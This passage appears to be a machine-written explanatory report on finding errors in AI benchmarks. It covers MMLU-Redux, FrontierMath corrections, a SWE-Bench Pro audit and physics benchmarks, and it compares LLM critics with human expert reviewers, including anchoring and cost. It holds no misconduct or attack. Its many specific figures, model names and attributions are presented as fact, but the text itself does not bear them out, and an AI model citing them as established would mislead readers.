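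The team tested these verdicts in three ways. First, it compared each model's judgements with the human decisions and recalculated the rankings with models in place of the human judges. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. However, people had seen only the 44 disputed claims. If the models replaced people only on those claims, about 2% of the 1,897 outcomes in the ranking could have changed, so the stable rankings are weak evidence that the verdicts were right. The human decisions also don't show whether the 566 unanimous verdicts were correct.

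Second, the team used the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the eight, as a proxy for the correct ones. The eight models each agreed with GPT-5.4 on 88% to 96% of critiques, although their accuracy on the questions themselves ranged from 16% to 99%. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95% of critiques. This supports the idea that checking an error is easier than solving the problem. But if most critiques were correct, as the panel's verdicts suggest, a model that upheld every one would also have had high agreement.

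The third test checked for missed errors. If two answers to the same question both survive criticism but contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found such a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. The low rate for the strongest models is encouraging, but this test cannot detect a mistake that both answers share.

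The three designs also treat gaps in a proof differently. CombiGraph-Vis presumes the official solution is correct unless someone can prove a mistake. OSVerify's search prompt instructs the model to report a gap if the argument depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. Marro and colleagues let a critic win by showing that an essential justification is missing. Their rule would suit official olympiad solutions poorly, because these routinely omit steps, but it could help when the reference solution is the only evidence for the answer key.

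### A lenient first pass and a strict second pass

A second pass allows the first one to flag items more readily. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 real errors, suppose each first-phase run finds 70% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the sound items. Suppose also that the second pass upholds 78% of the correct flags and 4% of the false ones, rates taken from OSVerify's stricter Putnam test.

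| First-pass rule | Flags sent on | Correct flags at the end | False flags at the end | Final precision | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three runs | 58 correct, 255 false | 45 | 10 | 82% | 75% |
| Two of three runs | 47 correct, 26 false | 37 | 1 | 97% | 61% |

The lenient rule finds eight more errors but sends more than four times as many items to the second pass.

The calculation assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. If the same terse solutions mislead both and the second pass upholds 40% of the false flags, the lenient rule keeps 102 of them and its precision falls to 31%. Using a different model, adding evidence such as the website's text, or requiring a witness could make shared mistakes less likely.

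A second pass cannot catch errors in items that the first pass cleared. If the fraction 6/2 had been the only error in the subsets item, the vote would have cleared the item, and no detector would have compared it with the website's text.

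## How the audits compare with human review

Most of the precision figures in the earlier sections depend on human verdicts, and people judge the hardest items in the CombiGraph-Vis audit. Both choices assume that people recognise errors reliably. When researchers first tested models as error detectors on MMLU, experts did far better than the models. On research-level mathematics and physics, models have since helped to find many errors that expert reviewers had missed.

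### Experts as the standard for MMLU

The 6.49% error rate for MMLU comes from a manual check in which Gema and colleagues had 14 experts examine 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. They called the re-annotated set MMLU-Redux. The experts asked the same things about every item, in this order:

1. Is the question clear and complete? If not, the label is "bad question clarity".
2. Are the answer options clear? If not, the label is "bad options clarity". This often meant that a parser had cut one option in two.
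3. Is exactly one option correct? If not, the label is "no correct answer" or "multiple correct answers".
4. Does the correct option match the key? If not, the label is "wrong ground truth".

Each question gets the label of the first test it fails, so a garbled question with a wrong answer key counts only as unclear. The experts also looked for each question's original source, which exposed copying errors in the keys. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower because the sample took the same number of questions from each subject, although the subjects differ in size. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the questions were faulty, most often because the key was wrong.

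The team then tested whether models could reproduce the experts' verdicts. They showed each question, with its options and answer key, to four models of the time and asked for "ok" or "not ok". The table shows the results for Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four. F2 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100 and gives recall more weight.

| Method | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.1% | 27.7 |
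| Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 48.9% | 40.3 |
| Plain instruction with Wikipedia passages | 82.6% | 41.9 |

The Wikipedia passages tripled recall, but most of the additional flags must have been false. The published scores imply a precision of roughly 17%. The F2 of 41.9 was also poor, since a detector that flagged every question in the sample would score about 33. The 17% and 33 are approximate because the published scores seem to be averages over subjects.

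These results are for models from 2024. In the 2026 preprint on MMLU, agreement among 12 newer models revealed 29 wrong answer keys that Gema and colleagues had not corrected.

### Errors that mathematicians missed in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is much harder to check than MMLU. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4.

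Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) reported that a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave the organisation's original estimate of the error rate as 7%. Before it began an AI-assisted review, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

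| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second human review of a subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
| May 2026 | Flags from the AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The May figure comes from a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which describes the flagged errors as fatal. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. A month later, it released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147 of the original 350.

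In these announcements, Epoch AI does not say which models it used, what instructions they received or how many of their flags the human reviewers upheld. The totals aren't enough to calculate the flags' precision either. A third of 350 is about 117 problems, so at least 30 of the 147 changed problems were not among those announced as flagged in May. The human reviewers may have found those errors, or the models may have flagged more problems after the announcement, since the review was still under way.

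The gap between 5% and 42% is too large to be sampling error in any reasonably sized subsample. The two reviews may have used different standards, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors in the 42% "small but critical", so the corrections were not cosmetic. More likely, the early reviewers read the solutions without reworking every problem, which makes small errors easy to miss when an argument would take days to reconstruct.

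The low estimate also affected how Epoch AI interpreted the models' failures. In October 2025, it found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. It guessed that this share would level off below 70% with repeated attempts. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. In October, the share of problems that no model had solved was also 43%. The two groups may not contain the same problems, but faulty problems probably explain part of the apparent limit on what models could solve. Epoch AI had also given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. GPT-5 solved none of them, but even a very good model would fail a problem with a wrong answer key.

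In a smaller case, one of the public problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had a mistake in its statement, according to the changelog. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed. A program that compared the models' answers with each other, as well as with the key, could have flagged the problem.

### How the corrections changed FrontierMath scores

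Epoch AI reports that all scores rose on the second version of FrontierMath and that the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record on the uncorrected version with 50% and 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The gap between the two models' scores reflects both the corrections to the problems and Claude Fable 5's greater ability in mathematics.

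*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, uses figures from secondary leaderboards to compare GPT-5.5's scores on the old and new versions of Tier 4. It reports about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. The first figure corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have solved 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or 71%.

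The reported score is slightly above that limit. The corrections can explain almost the whole rise only if GPT-5.5 solved nearly every corrected problem. Otherwise, some of the rise came from chance or different test settings. The margin of error on the new score is about seven points, so the corrections could have contributed considerably less than the full 37 points.

### Errors that engineers found more often than agents

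People found more errors than AI agents did in an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks. Each task describes a change to an existing program, and hidden tests check whether the model's code works. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI examined the 731 public tasks in two stages.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks then ran in parallel. In one, agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected each task's code, ran tests and studied failed attempts. The agents repeated this several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task after training on the types of error to look for.

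| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

All the percentages refer to the full 731 tasks. The engineers upheld 87% of the filter's flags, and the agents upheld 70%. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, but it doesn't explain why the count of 249 excludes 37 of these tasks. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agents did. The two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases for the categories the agents flagged.

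The other main faults were tests that demand details the instructions never mention, instructions that leave out necessary requirements, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour. These faults can make a good solution fail. Tests that check too little let an incomplete solution pass, so an agent may have no failure to investigate. This could explain why the two reviews differed most in this category, although OpenAI did not test this explanation.

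Such errors probably inflate scores. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 34.1% are broken, at least 14% of all tasks are both broken and passed. Weak tests may explain many of these passes. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original code in training.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so the audit does not measure how many errors the filter missed. The comparison is also between two reviews that each combined human and automated analysis. A person made the final decision in the agents' review, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view.

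### Who was at fault when a physics answer failed

Both of these audits checked whether items were broken. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to find out why answers had been marked wrong. A benchmark error meant that the problem or reference solution was defective, and a grader error meant that the scoring program had rejected a correct answer. Only the remaining cases counted as model errors.

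The team ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks, and the original graders rejected its answers to 250. Physics PhD students then classified these cases.

| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
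| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 4.8% of the rejected answers were the model's own mistakes. Many grader errors were simple. For example, PHYBench's program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One of the benchmark errors was an arithmetic slip by the author of an HLE-Physics question. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the key was −√2 instead of the correct 2 − √2. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so a reader could have rejected the key without solving the problem.

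Specialists reviewed every selected item in two benchmarks written by researchers, whether or not a model had failed it. They found defects in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 problems from CritPt, which covers many areas of current physics. They repaired all but three of these. One CritPt problem asked for an energy but did not specify which of two common conventions applied. The two conventions give results that differ by a factor of four, so a specialist added the missing formula.

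On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3% before the corrections and 78.7% after. Its average on CMT-Benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, its published score was 32.3%, and it reached 87.5% on the 54 problems the specialists kept. Ansari and colleagues obtained 82.6% with the original wording by using their own reference solutions and grader, so most of the increase on CritPt did not come from the repairs. They could not determine whether wrong keys or faulty grading had caused the low published score, because CritPt's official solutions are not public.

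The scores on the first four benchmarks have the one-sided bias described in the section on solving questions again, because nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers. On HLE-Physics, the team removed 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had already answered 104 of the remaining 116 correctly at least once in the audit run, so a high score on them was almost certain. The physicists may well have been right about all 86, but any wrong keys that GPT-5.6-Sol happened to match are still in the benchmark.

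Selecting questions by one model's failures can also favour that model in a comparison. GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last to first among the three main models on PHYBench, from 26.5% to 90.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46.5% to 89.9%. Fairer grading probably explains most of this change, and the final gap is negligible. A team comparing models would still need to review every model's failures.

### When the model's answer corrects the expert's

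The clearest reversal of roles comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research calculations with hard-to-guess answers. They collected 50 problems and tested several AI agents on them.

GPT-6 Astra, using web search and a computer, at first seemed to get several problems wrong. The team consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, and the specialists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis of the answers also revealed two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the team adjusted the grading to allow for this.

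A match between two derivations is strong evidence because the answers are long numbers or sequences. The evidence would be stronger if the specialists had solved the problems again without knowing Astra's result, but Chandra and colleagues do not describe such a check. Some specialists also used AI tools for their original solutions, so the human and machine answers were not always independent. This procedure would not reveal a mistake that Astra and a specialist both made.

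The experiment also gives reason to be wary of a model's complaints about a question. Without web search, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve. In an audit, one of the strongest models available would thus have flagged two sound items as flawed. On one problem, the agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used five-dimensional formulas from a related paper without adapting them to the question's four dimensions. A mistake like that could lead a model to confidently dispute a correct answer key.

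### Cost and time

Astra's run with web search cost about $116, or $2.33 per problem, so five independent attempts would cost around $12 per problem. A world expert would need up to a day to solve a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. These figures cover only solving the problems. Someone still has to examine each disagreement, and Chandra and colleagues do not report how long that took.

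Human reviews also lack enough people with the right knowledge. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they had no specialists for the rest, and only one person reviewed each of 54 of the 250 rejected answers on the other benchmarks. Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions, an average of about 400 per expert, and left 8,342 unchecked.

Automated screening can make expert review affordable by reducing the number of items to check. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 tasks, which took at least 1,430 reviews. Reviewing all of SWE-Bench Pro in the same way would have taken 3,655. However, errors that the filter overlooks never reach the experts, and reviewing a random sample of the cleared tasks would have shown how common those errors were.

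None of these audits reports the hours of human work and the cost of the models for the same set of confirmed errors, so the cost per error is unknown for both human and LLM review.

### How far human reviewers agree

Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on five MMLU subjects with many errors, using kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa for whether a question contained an error was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Reviewers seem to agree most when someone can prove the answer. When the answer depends on the question's wording or on which source to trust, experts disagree about as much as the models that audited Terminal-Bench 2.0.

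Two physics students reviewed 196 of the rejected answers and chose the same label for 140, or 71%. A third review settled the other 56. If each student used the three labels as often as they appear in the final results, the two would agree about 47% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.46.

In 34 of those disputes, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so both agreed that the model wasn't wrong. The other 22 are more troubling because the students disagreed about whether the model was wrong. The final results contain only 12 model errors, so both students can have blamed the model at most 12 times. So when at least one student blamed the model, the other usually didn't.

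The main finding would hold even if the model had been wrong in all 22 disputed cases as well as the 12 final ones, because its mistakes would still account for only 14% of the rejected answers. The disagreement matters more for decisions about individual questions, because the team removed every question with a benchmark error and kept those with a model error.

For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, only one specialist reviewed each question, so nobody knows how often a second specialist would have agreed. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements. Their own specialists found defects in 21 of the 56 problems they reviewed. Together, these results support the claim that a large share of the benchmark was faulty, but comparing the two lists of problems would test the reviewers better.

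### Reviewers who see the critique first

Human reviewers can anchor on a critique just as a model anchors on an answer key. If they read a plausible explanation of an error before working on the item, they may check only whether the explanation sounds right and never solve the problem themselves. The audits differed widely in how well they protected reviewers from this.

| Reviewers | What they had before their first judgement |
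|---|---|
| Physicians for MedCalc-Bench | The patient's case and the question, without either label |
| Engineers for SWE-Bench Pro | The task, its tests and the reference solution |
| Specialists for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark | The problem, for which they had to outline an approach before reading any reference solution |
| Students for the other physics benchmarks | The problem, the reference solution, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review |
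| Specialists for TheoPhysEval | Their own solution and a model's conflicting result |

Anchoring can make an audit look more precise than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 flags are correct. A reviewer who doesn't see the critiques confirms 57 of the real errors and mistakenly accepts four false flags, so the measured precision is 61%. Another reviewer reads the critiques first, confirms the same 57 and accepts 12 false flags, so the measured precision for the same set of flags is 69%.

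The 71% agreement among the physics students may be too high, because both students in a pair read the same AI-written review, which could have swayed them toward the same answer. Ansari and colleagues did not measure the review's influence. They could have done so by withholding the review from a random half of the students and comparing how often each half blamed the benchmark.

OpenAI's procedure was more careful because the engineers saw the automated analysis only after forming their own judgement. They found more broken tasks and more faults per task than the agents did, so they were evidently not just copying the agents' verdicts. However, they reviewed only flagged tasks, so they may still have expected each one to have a fault.

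A critique can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. Someone who has confirmed a misprint may move on without noticing that the answer key is wrong too. Reviewers can avoid this by recording their own findings first, as the engineers did, and then checking the critique for anything they missed. This keeps most of the benefit of the critique but takes more time, because reviewers must first examine every item without its help.

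### Whose verdict should count

There are good reasons to keep human reviewers as the standard. Whether a question is ambiguous depends on what a competent reader would assume, and specialists know their field's conventions. They also know what a task is supposed to measure, which helps them notice when a test accepts unfinished work. If models decided which answer keys were right, any mistake they shared would count as correct. A strong model can also declare a solvable problem impossible, as Astra did twice.

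The opposing argument is that human verdicts have been least reliable on the hardest items, where they are now most needed. Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and 42% still needed changes. Specialists wrote CMT-Benchmark, and other specialists found defects in 60% of it. Experts labelled the proofs in Hard2Verify, and five of the 42 they marked valid were invalid.

The second argument is strongest where a calculation or proof can settle the dispute. In TheoPhysEval, the specialists could find the mistakes in their own work once they knew where to look, so they did not have to trust Astra. People still decided which answer was right, but they no longer treated their first solutions as the standard. A question about virology or an unclear coding task may have no such calculation or proof, and agreement among several independent experts remains the best evidence available.

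These comparisons don't show how many errors today's models and experts would each find if they worked separately on the same random items. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, both groups saw only tasks that a filter had flagged. The physics students saw only answers that a grader had rejected. Gema and colleagues compared people and models on an unfiltered sample, but they used models from 2024. They also scored those models against the experts' labels, so any error that a model found and the experts had missed counted against the model.
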